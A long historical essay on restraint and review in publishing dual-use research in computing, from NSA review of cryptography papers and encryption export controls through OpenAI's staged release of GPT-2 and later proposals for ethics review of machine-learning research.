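The government had firmer legal powers over patents. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the Patent Office had to keep an invention secret if the head of a defence agency believed that disclosing it would harm national security. In April 1978 George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received such an order for an encryption device. He faced two years in prison and a $10,000 fine if he described its principles to anyone but federal agents. The order gave no reason, duration or instructions for appeal. Three engineers in Seattle received another for a cheap voice scrambler. After protests and press coverage, officials withdrew both orders within the year.

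The NSA also tried to influence which research was funded. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) recounts its dealings with the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main civilian funder of computer science. In 1975 an NSF grant holder who also worked with the NSA said that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. The NSF's lawyers found no such law. In April 1977 two NSA officials visited the NSF and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control of the field. Fred Weingarten, who ran the NSF programme, agreed to send them proposals for technical comment but refused to accept "secret reviews", meaning advice to reject a project for reasons he could not be told. Three weeks later one of the officials thanked the NSF for agreeing to consider the security implications of grants, although the NSF had not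 agreed to do so.

The committee found "no shred of evidence" that a private citizen's work on codes was secret from the start, as information about nuclear weapons is under the law on Restricted Data. It also complained that the academics then discussing publication limits with the NSA had still not received a May 1978 Justice Department opinion. In it, the department's lawyers had concluded that the export rules were unconstitutional where they required private scientists to get permission before disclosing their ideas about cryptography. They thought a prepublication review requirement might be lawful if it had precise guidelines and proper safeguards. Inman disagreed with the lawyers about the export rules.

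In August 1980 the NSF told Adleman by telephone that it would not pay for parts of his next project. Inman called the next day to say that the NSA wanted to fund them. Adleman feared that the agency would classify his results and described the arrangement as a "frightening collusion". The NSF backed down and gave him the grant in December, on the condition that he report anything that might need classifying and delay publication for up to 60 days while officials reviewed it. MIT objected to the same wording in Rivest's grant and negotiated a milder version, pointing out that it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts.

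An NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs shows how little early review could catch. The agency had seen and passed the earlier application that funded the invention of RSA, because it was worded so generally that the reviewers "did not spot the threat". They were probably the best-qualified reviewers in the country. The danger is clear from a biologist's proposal to make a flu virus spread between mammals, but a mathematician who proposes to study hard computations may not know what will come of it. A review system modelled on biology's would therefore work less well for such work.

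### Voluntary review

Inman first wanted a law similar to the Atomic Energy Act to restrict cryptographic research. The bill failed because Congress was trying to free American companies from military restrictions on trade, and the Carter administration wanted to loosen the Pentagon's control. He then tried persuasion. In 1980 the American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up the Public Cryptography Study Group. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel.

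The group considered compulsory review and rejected it. None of the members had asked for a security clearance, so they could not judge how great the danger was, and they thought researchers would cooperate more readily with a voluntary scheme. Early in 1981 they recommended a trial that would work like this:

- The NSA would say which topics it wanted to see, after consulting the scientific societies.
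- Authors would send it their manuscripts at the same time as they sent them to a journal.
- The agency would reply promptly and explain any request for changes, cuts or delay as far as it could.
- An author who disagreed could go to a committee of five, two of them chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser.
- Authors and journals remained free to ignore the result.

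By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers, according to Wallerstein. It found security problems in two and settled both with the authors. Landau counts 35 papers and also reports that two drew requests for changes, which she calls minor. Judging by these numbers, the scheme probably burdened researchers little. Its benefit is harder to judge, because nobody outside the agency could compare the two papers before and after review or know how many sensitive papers were never submitted. The NSA itself worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one containing a radical breakthrough, would slip through and do serious damage. It also disliked reviewing papers that journals were already sending to referees.

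Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the proposal. He argued that no one could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working code systems. He feared that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory, and that the NSA would use the group's report as evidence that controls were needed. In his view, the public had far more to gain from good codes than the NSA had to lose, and the agency should do its job "in the old-fashioned way: stay ahead of others". He was wrong about compulsion, as the review stayed voluntary until it ended. His point about basic research was stronger, because RSA depends on the difficulty of factoring, which number theorists had studied for centuries without codes in mind.

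A panel advising the NSF called the NSA's scheme for voluntary review of mathematicians' papers "unnecessary, unprecedented, and likely to cause damage". The scheme did have a precedent, since Breit's committee had reviewed fission papers on much the same voluntary terms in 1940. But the NSA was asking mathematicians to trust it in peacetime, and it would not tell them what it feared.

Wallerstein doubted that other fields could copy the arrangement. Only a few dozen people worked on cryptography, most of them knew one another, and they published fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA used cryptography itself, so it had the expertise to judge manuscripts, and troublesome papers were rare. He thought the government would find it far harder to tell what a single paper meant for national security in most sciences. Machine learning is now very different in all these respects. It produces tens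 of thousands of papers a year, and no agency knows the work better than the companies do.

Landau put the dispute in the same historical sequence that Zunger would use 35 years later, but drew a different lesson. She wrote that physicists had lost their innocence and their freedom from government control at Los Alamos, that biologists had lost theirs when the National Institutes of Health began to regulate recombinant DNA in 1976, and that it was now mathematicians' turn. She treated the restrictions on other sciences as a misfortune to avoid and quoted Fermi's warning that American science would lose its lead unless research was free. Her history was incomplete, because physicists had censored themselves before Los Alamos and biologists had asked for the pause that led to regulation. She argued more persuasively that ideas for building bombs differ sharply from ideas for securing computers.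 In 1972 and 1973 the Soviet Union had bought huge amounts of American grain on good terms after listening to telephone calls to and from the Department of Agriculture, and encrypting those calls would have served national security.

### The end of review and the fight over exports

The NSA's review lasted about ten years. Inman recalled that it "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography multiplied. Banks, telephone companies and software firms needed codes, and many of the people designing them had no connection to the small group that had agreed to the review.

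The agency had also limited the encryption people could use. In the 1970s it helped shape the Data Encryption Standard, which banks and other businesses adopted. A key is a string of bits, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an attacker has to try. The NSA wanted IBM, which designed the standard, to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They compromised on 56, which made the key 256 times easier to guess than a 64-bit one. Inman said in 1979 that the charge of tampering was "totally false", but he later acknowledged that the agency had wanted codes strong enough to stop a business rival but not a government. By 1998 a campaign group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, could build a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

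The other tool was export law, which classed encryption software as a munition. American companies could generally sell mass-market programs abroad only if the keys were short, usually 40 bits, and many sold the same weak version at home to avoid making two. In 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and anti-nuclear campaigner, gave away a program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) that put strong encryption on ordinary computers. Copies soon spread abroad over the internet. Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. During the investigation, in 1995, MIT Press published PGP's entire source code as a book, because the rules did not cover printed books. Foreign readers could scan the code back into a computer.

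In 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise called the Clipper Chip, which would have given telephones strong encryption while the government held a copy of every key, for use with a warrant. The next year Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, published a way to defeat the key-copying feature. Buyers did not want the chip, foreign customers had no reason to trust it, and the plan failed.

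Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued in 1995 for the right to publish an encryption program without a licence. A federal judge held that source code was speech under the First Amendment, and in 1999 a panel of appeal judges agreed. The full appeal court decided to rehear the case, which cancelled the panel's ruling, but the government changed its rules before the hearing. It had already moved commercial encryption off the munitions list in 1996. In January 2000 it allowed companies to export retail products with keys of any length after a technical review, and let people post encryption source code online if they notified the government.

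The strongest evidence that officials were persuaded, and not just defeated, is a 1996 study by a National Research Council committee. Unlike the study group of 1980, most of the committee's members had clearances and had heard the classified arguments. The committee concluded that wider use of cryptography would do the country more good than harm. But the export rules changed mainly when software companies were losing sales to foreign competitors and the government was at risk of losing in court.

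Both sides later had second thoughts. Inman told Corrigan-Gibbs that foreign governments had taken up the new methods much more slowly than he had feared, so the damage to intelligence was smaller. If he faced the decision again, he would ask how soon researchers could get good encryption into use. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as an example of the harm weak security could do. Hellman still thought he had mostly been right, but he was ashamed of how he had decided. During the dispute he had told himself to forget about what was right, because he would never have more influence on society. He realised this while watching a documentary in which physicists explained why they had kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat. He thought they had decided what they wanted to do and then found reasons for it, as he had. He said his own decision "could have been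 something as bad as inventing nuclear weapons".

### Refusing to build missile defence

In March 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to shoot down nuclear missiles in flight. It needed software to detect thousands of objects, tell warheads from decoys, and aim weapons at the warheads within minutes. Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) began campaigning against the plan that year. The group had grown out of worries at a Xerox laboratory that computer errors might start a nuclear war.

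David Parnas, a leading software engineer, had worked for the US Navy for years and had no objection to defence research. In 1985 he joined a panel that advised the managers of the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) on computing, at $1,000 a day, but he resigned within weeks and published his reasons in a set of short essays. He argued that programmers get large systems to work by running them under real conditions and fixing what fails. SDI's programmers would not know what the enemy's missiles and decoys looked like, could not rehearse a nuclear war, and would have no time to repair the software during one. He concluded that no one could trust the software, so the United States would not dare give up its own missiles and SDI would not make nuclear weapons obsolete as promised.

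Other members of the panel answered that a looser design, in which groups of weapons worked largely on their own, would be easier to build and test. Their argument had some merit as a matter of military usefulness, since a defence that stopped half the missiles might still deter an attack. But Parnas was disputing what Reagan had promised the public, and his case against that was much stronger.

Thousands of scientists and engineers, many of them physicists, pledged to refuse SDI money. The government still spent about $30 billion on the programme before the Clinton administration renamed and redirected it in 1993. The critics helped make Congress sceptical, but their influence is hard to separate from that of the plan's cost and the end of the Cold War. Parnas offers a better model than Wiener for a researcher who wants to be heard, because he gave technical reasons that others could check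 and published more because of his objection. CPSR dissolved in 2013, the year Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed how much of the world's communications the agency was collecting.

### Cryptographers and the atomic scientists

Snowden's disclosures prompted Phillip Rogaway, a cryptographer at the University of California, Davis, to compare his field with physics. In a lecture in Auckland in December 2015, he accused cryptographers of failing the public. He argued that they had helped companies and governments protect themselves while ordinary people had almost no privacy online, and that they had come to treat their subject as a set of puzzles. *The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work* (Rogaway, 2015) opens with the Russell–Einstein manifesto and presents the physicists who campaigned against nuclear weapons as an example to follow.

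"The Moral Character of Cryptographic Work", a 2015 essay by Phillip Rogaway, urged cryptographers to choose problems for their social value, work on tools against mass surveillance, and think carefully before taking military money. Among papers at the field's main American conference that acknowledged external funding from US sources, he counted fewer than 15 per cent that named the Defense Department between 2000 and 2010, and 65 per cent from 2012 to 2015. He also reported that the NSA had tried to block one of his NSF grants in 1996, and that the NSF programme manager had refused.

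Rogaway acknowledged the limits of his model. He wrote that American weapons makers had never had trouble hiring scientists, and that the post-war turn to social responsibility was "less a turn than a sideways glance". He was less accurate when he said that the physicists who worked on disarmament were, with few exceptions, not the ones who had built the bomb. Szilard, Franck and Rotblat had all worked on it, and the Federation of American Scientists grew out of the Manhattan Project's sites. The error weakens his argument a little, because if bomb-makers often became campaigners, they may have been moved by guilt or inside knowledge, and cryptographers who had never built a surveillance system had less of either.

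Rogaway urged cryptographers to study different questions and publish the answers. His essay is about the choice of topic and offers almost no argument for withholding results, so it doesn't support calls for machine learning researchers to publish less.

### Killer robots and the plutonium of AI

In July 2015, the Future of Life Institute (2015), a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks, released an open letter at a conference in Buenos Aires calling for a ban on offensive weapons that choose and attack targets "beyond meaningful human control". Eventually 20,171 people signed it, including 2,981 researchers in AI or robotics. The signatories pointed out that chemists and biologists had broadly supported the treaties against chemical and biological weapons, and that most physicists had supported bans on nuclear weapons in space and on blinding lasers. Like chemists, they did not want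 a few weapon-makers to tarnish their field and turn the public against it.

Professional pride is a sensible motive, and it had worked on the chemical industry in the 1980s. The comparison is weaker on enforcement. The signatories say, in a passage reprinted in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, that autonomous weapons, unlike nuclear ones, "require no costly or hard-to-obtain raw materials". They meant this as a reason for urgency, because such weapons would become cheap and reach terrorists and dictators, but it is also a reason to doubt that a treaty would hold. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention can visit plants and count drums of precursor, but an armed drone that needs a human's permission to fire may differ by only a few lines of software from one that does not.

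The signatories asked for a ban on weapons, not for limits on research. Many of the methods that let a drone recognise a vehicle also let a car avoid one, and nobody proposed to stop publishing them. Communications of the ACM (2015) reported that the organisers hoped to advance talks at the United Nations. By the end of 2019, those talks had produced 11 guiding principles but no treaty.

Luke Stark, a researcher at Microsoft, went further in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI* (2019), an article in a magazine for computing students. He argued that the technology is harmful by its nature, whatever its makers intend, just as plutonium is toxic because of its structure. Facial recognition software turns a face into numbers and compares them with numbers from other faces. Stark held that societies have constructed race by sorting people according to numerical features of their bodies,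 so even perfectly accurate software would push a society towards racism. He thought the benefits were meagre because other ways of checking identity already worked. He compared using facial recognition to confirm people's identity online to heating houses with plutonium, a fuel that makes sense only for something like a distant space probe. He wanted the technology banned except for a few narrow uses, such as devices for blind people under strict supervision.

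Stark expected readers to find the metaphor alarmist, but argued that comparisons with older technologies can reveal real similarities. His claim about race is the hardest to accept, because a phone can check whether a face is its owner's without putting anyone in a racial category. As evidence of bias he cited a study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, which found that commercial software made far more errors on darker-skinned women. But that software guessed people's gender rather than identifying them. His argument about surveillance is more convincing. People cannot change or hide their faces, cameras are widespread, and governments already hold named photographs. China's treatment of the Uyghurs, which he mentions, shows how a state can use such a system against a minority.

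The plutonium metaphor also fails where nuclear controls have worked best, in tracking material. Governments can count plutonium but not copies of a program that runs on an ordinary computer, so they would have to restrict who uses the program. *The “plutonium of AI”* (2019), in The Ploughshares Monitor, reports that San Francisco did this in May 2019, when it barred its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition. Others wanted to regulate the technology without banning it, because police could use it to find a missing child.

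In *Toxic tech?* (2019), an Observer columnist remarked that one could spend a long time in Silicon Valley before hearing sentiments like Stark's. Two years later Facebook announced that it would stop recognising faces in users' photographs and delete the stored data for more than a billion people. This was a real retreat from a product, but the research that made the product possible remained public.

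### Whether openness proved safer

There was restraint in computing before modern AI, at least in cryptography, where researchers put up with secrecy orders, grant conditions and export licences and cooperated with prepublication review for about a decade. The NSA started nearly all of these restrictions and reviews. Wiener, Parnas and the signatories of 2015 acted out of conscience, but they were trying to keep their skills out of weapons, and only Wiener proposed withholding results. Zunger was wrong about this history but closer to right about its outcome, because none of it left computer science with a lasting institution for judging dangerous work.

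Cryptographers dropped review because the field outgrew the scheme, not because someone had shown that openness was safer. The export rules gave way under commercial and legal pressure. The evidence that openness is safer came mostly afterwards and is fairly good. Strong encryption now protects payments, medical records and government business. When the United States needed a new encryption standard in the late 1990s, it invited designs from anywhere, let cryptographers around the world attack them in public, and chose one by two Belgians. Few experts today would trust a code whose design was secret.

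Criminals also use the same mathematics to hide their messages, and gangs use public-key encryption to lock hospitals out of their own files and demand a ransom. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say what encryption has kept them from intercepting. Secrecy would probably have only delayed these harms. James Ellis, at Britain's signals intelligence agency, had the idea of public-key cryptography by 1970, and his colleague Clifford Cocks found the equivalent of RSA in 1973. The agency kept both secret until 1997, but by then academics had been using their own versions for twenty years.

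Openness served cryptography well largely because encryption is a defence. A published cipher helps everyone who has something to protect, and when an attack on it is published, they know to switch to another. In 1994 Peter Shor of Bell Labs published a fast method of factoring that would break RSA, but it needed a large quantum computer, which nobody then knew how to build. That gave cryptographers time to design replacements, and the American standards agency issued the first of them in 2024. A machine learning result that attackers could use the same day would give defenders no such time.

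## Withholding a language model, 2018–2021

Machine learning developed with the openness that cryptographers had fought for. By 2018 researchers posted most new work online, often with the code, and those who held something back usually did so to protect a commercial idea or stay ahead of a rival. That February, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report by 26 authors from universities, companies and non-profit groups, argued that sharing every new capability by default also strengthens criminals and repressive governments. It urged researchers to learn from fields with longer experience of the problem.

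### What older fields could offer

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists chemistry, biological engineering, cryptography and nuclear technology as histories worth studying, but does little of that study itself. For instance, it asks whether anyone has ever dealt with dual-use concerns effectively, but does not answer. It is most specific about cryptography, which it treats mainly as a warning. Like encryption, AI runs on ordinary computers, consists of algorithms rather than physical objects, has a huge range of legitimate uses, and can protect people as well as harm them. Governments might therefore try export controls on AI, as they did with encryption, and Brundage and colleagues thought this "may well be a path we should avoid".

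They were more hopeful about prepublication review. A laboratory would consider what might happen if a capability became widely available, then decide how much to publish. It could release a rough description, an outline of the algorithm, the source code, or a trained model with a tutorial, and each step would reduce the skill needed to copy the work. They imagined an institution that would hold a paper until safeguards existed, while the researchers kept credit for the discovery. Gregory Breit had offered fission researchers a similar arrangement in 1940.

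Another option was central access, in which customers send requests to a model on a company's computers without receiving the model itself. The company can limit how fast people use it and forbid harmful uses in its terms. But this gives the company a lot of power, and some participants at the Oxford workshop that led to the report considered concentration of power the biggest threat from AI. The report called for anyone who withheld research to explain why in public, so that no one could present commercial secrecy as caution.

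Three of them, Miles Brundage, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, had a chance to try out these ideas a year later, when they and four others signed OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2.

### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco, announced the language model GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. It had trained the model's 1.5 billion weights on 8 million web pages to predict the next word of a text. GPT-2 writes by predicting a word, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Given an opening paragraph, it could continue in the same style for a page or more. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), about half of the samples were reasonable on subjects common online, such as Brexit. The model could do badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes described fires burning under water.

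OpenAI published a technical paper and a version of the model less than a tenth of the full size. It withheld the full model's weights, the training code and the training data because it feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment and did not claim to be sure it was right. It pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields that had long debated responsible publication. It expected that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but hoped to limit how many did so at first while the field discussed what to do. Clark told MIT Technology Review that a field trying to build artificial general intelligence would need "a huge amount of historical examples" of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating one. Unlike the physicists who stopped publishing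 in 1940 out of fear of a particular enemy and weapon, OpenAI was partly practicing for later models.

In May OpenAI adopted staged release, which means publishing a model in steps, smaller or safer versions first, while watching for misuse.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | Access to larger versions |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | OpenAI keeps them |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI begins sharing them with partners in AI and security |
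| August | 774 million | Four universities and institutes study the full model |
| November | 1.5 billion | Anyone can download the full model |

Some critics objected more to how OpenAI announced its decision than to the decision itself. The Electronic Frontier Foundation took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but warned against hinting at dangers without backing them up. Oren Etzioni, whose own institute had released a language model in stages, applauded the intention but doubted "whether all the fanfare was warranted". *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, an essay in The Gradient, defended the decision and argued that fake media had never been so easy to generate, and that people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

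### Replication

GPT-2 was mostly a larger version of an earlier OpenAI model. OpenAI had also explained that it built the training data from web pages linked in Reddit posts with a score of at least three. Anyone with the skill and enough computing power could therefore try to reproduce the model. By August OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had succeeded.

For six months, none of these developers published a full-size copy of GPT-2. Hugging Face, a company that distributes models, decided not to release a large version, and the Israeli company AI21 Labs released only a small version of its text generator. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recounts that Connor Leahy, then a student in Munich, announced on Twitter that he had replicated GPT-2 and would release it in defiance of OpenAI. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI staff and others. He still thought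 the model was fairly harmless, but he did not want to undermine a norm of caution that might matter for later models.

The custom broke down in late August, when two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their version of GPT-2. They wanted to show that a malicious actor could easily copy the model and that partial publication was therefore futile. They supported the first claim better than the second, because few spammers can train a model of that size, and those who couldn't had no full-size model to download until the students published theirs.

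Stanford researchers and their colleagues later wrote that staged release was meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), they argued that because developers usually pick their own outside testers and can drop them, testers may hesitate to publish unflattering results. They proposed that a neutral board choose who gets early access.

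Staged release also requires a developer to keep the model's weights secret. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before releasing the weights. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked after 12 days, too soon for serious study of the risks.

### The evidence on misuse

When OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November 2019, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Its staff had seen people discuss using the model for spam and phishing, but had found no working code and no actual cases. The ethicist Thilo Hagendorff (2019), in *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning*, doubted that such monitoring could find much, because it mainly covered online communities, where a government or a well-organised criminal group was unlikely to announce its plans.

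The partners' experiments were more informative. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI reasoned that releasing the full model added little risk. Most of the increase in credibility had come with the 774-million version, which OpenAI had already released in August.

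Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies fine-tuned GPT-2 on extremist writing and got it to produce propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. This showed that misuse was possible, but it did not show that extremists lacked propaganda or would gain from having more.

OpenAI also built a program that detected text from the full model about 95 per cent of the time, but judged it too inaccurate to use alone. If a website checked 10,000 posts, 100 of them machine-written, a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time on both human and machine text would catch 95 of the machine-written posts and wrongly flag 495 written by people. In August, OpenAI had estimated that a practical system would need to be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

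By 2026 training a model like GPT-2 was a classroom exercise. In 2024 Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founders, trained one of the same size in a day for $672. The cheap, fluent fakes that OpenAI feared appeared, but they came from far better models. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five covert influence operations that were using its models, and that none seemed to have gained much of an audience from using them. This evidence covers only the operations OpenAI caught and the models of that time, but it suggests that in 2019 propagandists' main difficulty was getting people to read and believe their material, which GPT-2 would not have solved. The developers who limited releases in 2026 were more worried about models that could break into computers.

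The delay therefore probably prevented little harm, and it held other researchers back for only nine months. It mattered more as a precedent, though later practice soon moved away from staged release. In June 2020 OpenAI offered GPT-3, a model about a hundred times larger than GPT-2, only as an online service. This was the central access that Brundage and colleagues had described, now usually called structured access. It also let OpenAI charge for the model, so outsiders could no longer easily tell whether the company was restricting access out of caution or to make money. A year later EleutherAI, a volunteer group that Leahy had helped to found, released a model four times the size of GPT-2 for anyone to download.

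### Shevlane and Dafoe's factors

The GPT-2 dispute prompted Shevlane and Dafoe's framework, which is the basis for the last three of the five questions applied to chemistry, physics and biology. The framework's factors are questions to ask about a result before releasing it, first from the attacker's point of view and then from the defender's, rather than terms in a formula.

The first consideration in deciding whether to publish is whether attackers would discover the result on their own, which matters more if they share what they know with each other. Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attacker. Russia's intelligence services may not need a published text generator, but a small fraud gang might. The form of the result also matters, because many groups can rebuild a model from a paper even though few could have had the original idea.

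Attackers must also come across the work, understand it and be able to apply it. Defensive knowledge can help them too. If a laboratory publishes a program that detects fake text, a forger can run drafts through it and keep the ones that pass.

Publication helps defenders only if a defence is available and they would not have found it alone. A small change may fix a weakness, unless the weakness is basic to how the technology works. Warning of a hidden flaw is useful, but a warning is redundant when everyone can already see how people might misuse a technology. Publication is more useful if it brings in many new people to look for a solution. For fake text on social media, the main defenders are companies such as Facebook, which employ many AI researchers and were likely to make the relevant discoveries themselves.

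The last factor is how hard it is to spread the defence. Changing a website's code in one place is much easier for its owner than persuading millions of people to change their habits. The greater the possible harm, the larger the overall effect, whether good or bad.

The table applies these factors to three examples. The text generator is GPT-2 as it stood in 2019.

| Factor | A flaw in a popular program | Mutations that help a virus spread | The weights of a text generator |
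|---|---|---|---|
| Independent discovery by attackers | Likely, since many people search for flaws | Unlikely outside a few laboratories | Likely for some governments, hard for most fraudsters |
| Ability to absorb and apply it | High if working attack code comes with it | Low without a laboratory and practised skill | High for anyone who can run the software |
| Available defence | A patch, often within weeks | Vaccines or drugs for some viruses, none for others | Unreliable detectors and more sceptical readers |
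| Cost of spreading the defence | Low, through automatic updates | High, because people need doses | Low for a filter on one website, high for readers' habits |

The software flaw is the easiest case, and the custom of warning the maker before publishing suits it well. The virus is a harder case. Few people could use the paper, which favours publication, but the defence is slow and a single successful use could kill many people. The case for publishing is stronger if a vaccine is likely within a reasonable time.

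GPT-2 does worst on defence, because no patch can stop people from believing what they read. But the likely harm was far smaller than a pandemic, and the delay did little damage. On these factors, it was reasonable to wait a few months and then release the model once the Brown students and others had published models of similar size. Another reader could rate some of the factors differently, and the framework gives no way to weigh one against another.

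### Arguments borrowed from computer security

Shevlane and Dafoe also argued that both sides in the GPT-2 debate had borrowed their ideas from computer security, where publication usually helps defence. OpenAI called its policy "responsible disclosure", the established term for warning a software maker before publishing a flaw. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), from the teaching organisation fast.ai, was one of the first published arguments for releasing the model. A zero-day is a software flaw that its maker does not yet know about. Gokaslan objected to OpenAI's long delay, pointing out that security researchers often wait only about a month.

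Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI made the fullest case for openness. In 2019 they built Grover, a text generator designed specifically to write fake news. They published the code, gave the larger versions to researchers who asked by email, and released those versions to everyone several months later. They argued that malicious actors could easily build such a model themselves, that secrecy was a poor defence, and that people who want to stop an attack need to study it.

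They had evidence for the last point. Grover recognised its own fake articles with 92 per cent accuracy, while the best detectors built on other models managed 73 per cent. But the team also found that if a forger discarded the articles the detector caught, the rest were harder to detect unless the detector trained on many of them. Publishing Grover helped people detect fakes, but the benefit didn't last. In January 2023 OpenAI launched a public detector that identified only about a quarter of machine-written text, and withdrew it that July.

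Richard Socher, the chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, first criticised OpenAI by arguing that language models like GPT-2 were not dangerous. In September 2019 his team published CTRL, a slightly larger model, in full and at once. By then he accepted that the models carried dangers, but he saw this as a reason for openness because researchers needed access to the tools to guard against misuse. He recommended release both when he thought the models were safe and when he thought they were not, which suggests that he favoured openness before he had the security argument for it.

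Shevlane and Dafoe rightly object to this reasoning, since publishing a problem so that people can fix it makes sense only when someone can fix it. Their claim about where the ideas came from is harder to prove, because it relies on shared vocabulary and a few interviews. Machine learning researchers had published openly for years before anyone compared a language model to a software flaw, so they may have used the language of computer security to defend a custom they already valued for other reasons, such as letting universities study models that they could not afford to train.

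### The case for forbidden knowledge

Hagendorff wanted machine learning researchers to accept that some results are "forbidden knowledge", too sensitive, dangerous or taboo to produce or share. People have banned knowledge on religious grounds, or because scientists could gain it only by cruel experiments. Hagendorff was concerned with results that others could use to do harm. He proposed judging them by how large the harm could be, how soon it could happen, how easily people could get the knowledge, how much skill they would need to misuse it, and whether anyone would notice the misuse.

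Hagendorff's best example is a 2018 paper by Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang, who trained software to guess from photographs whether a person was gay. They wrote that their findings exposed a threat to the privacy and safety of gay people, but that withholding them would deprive people of the chance to take precautions. Another researcher, John Leuner, later confirmed the findings and kept the source of his data secret to make misuse harder. Hagendorff thought Kosinski and Wang were naive to hope for tolerant, well-educated societies. The factors above support him, because people can't change their faces to protect themselves, and the countries that persecute gay people are the least likely to outlaw such software. The best argument for Kosinski and Wang is that a government could have secretly built the same software with common tools.

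Some of his other examples are weaker. Facebook researchers changed an experiment with two negotiating programs because they wanted the programs to negotiate in English. He repeated a popular story that Facebook shut the programs down to stay in control after they developed their own language.

Hagendorff also answered the claim that if one group does not do the research, another will. He replied that another group might not do it either, and that restraint spreads by example. The first reply is right. For the second, he cited studies of moral behaviour, including work on solar panels and diets, which differ greatly from competition between laboratories. The response to OpenAI's withholding of GPT-2 is better evidence, and it is mixed. Hugging Face and AI21 Labs followed OpenAI's example within months, but the Brown students and Salesforce did not.

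He acknowledged several obstacles. Scientists who assess their own work have a reason to play down its risks, and other researchers can't easily check a result that its authors keep secret. A laboratory may withhold a model to attract publicity. Authors can also avoid journals by posting papers online. When two mathematicians asked colleagues what they would do with a fast way of factoring numbers that could break codes, they typically answered that they would post it immediately.

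Hagendorff proposed a state agency for AI that would monitor new techniques, keep some information classified and educate the public. He did not explain how it would gain the expertise to judge those techniques, which the National Security Agency had when it reviewed cryptography papers. He also wavered on what to restrict. At one point he wrote that ethics requires researchers to refrain from conducting or publishing research in certain areas, but he concluded that limits should apply only to how scientists share their results. The second position is easier to defend because the same basic methods serve so many purposes. However, it leaves researchers free to create knowledge that they must then keep secret.

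### Guidance and researchers' opinions

The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and campaign groups, held a dinner with OpenAI in early 2019 to discuss publication and began a joint project that June. In May 2021 it issued six recommendations. It asked researchers to disclose more about their work and to make discussing its consequences normal. It advised research leaders to review those consequences earlier in a project and to commend staff who identify harmful ones. It also asked conferences and journals to consider consequences in peer review and to set up a separate process for risky papers.

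Early review is the most useful of these ideas, because by the time a paper reaches a journal, the researchers strongly want to publish it. But the recommendations were voluntary. They did not specify which results were too dangerous to publish or give anyone the power to stop a paper.

Researchers appeared willing to accept some review. In September and October 2019, when OpenAI was still withholding the full GPT-2, Baobao Zhang and colleagues surveyed people who had presented papers at two leading machine learning conferences. The survey, published in 2021, drew 524 responses, from about one in six of the people invited. A clear majority agreed that institutions working on machine learning should review research before publication to assess potential harms.

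Most respondents also thought that authors should always share their results and a description of their methods. Far fewer thought that authors should always share code, training data or trained models. So a laboratory that published a paper in 2019 but withheld the model's weights was not breaking a norm that most researchers in the field accepted.

The low response rate is a reason for caution because researchers who care about ethics may have been more likely to reply. Researchers can also support review in principle without committing to much when the reviewer is their own employer and nobody has said what happens if it objects.

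## Ethics review of machine-learning research, 2020–2026

Most researchers surveyed in 2019 favoured review of machine-learning research, and some review began in 2020. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, asked authors to write about the consequences of their work and sent a few papers to ethics specialists. Stanford University made some of its research grants depend on a review of possible harms. Two researchers in France later proposed applying biology's rules for dangerous experiments to language models.

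### The gap that review boards left

Institutional review boards at American universities protect the people in experiments, and under federal rules they are not supposed to consider the long-range effects of applying the findings. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that many boards therefore decline to review AI research that has no human subjects. A team that trains a surveillance program on existing photographs may never have to justify the project to anyone outside its laboratory.

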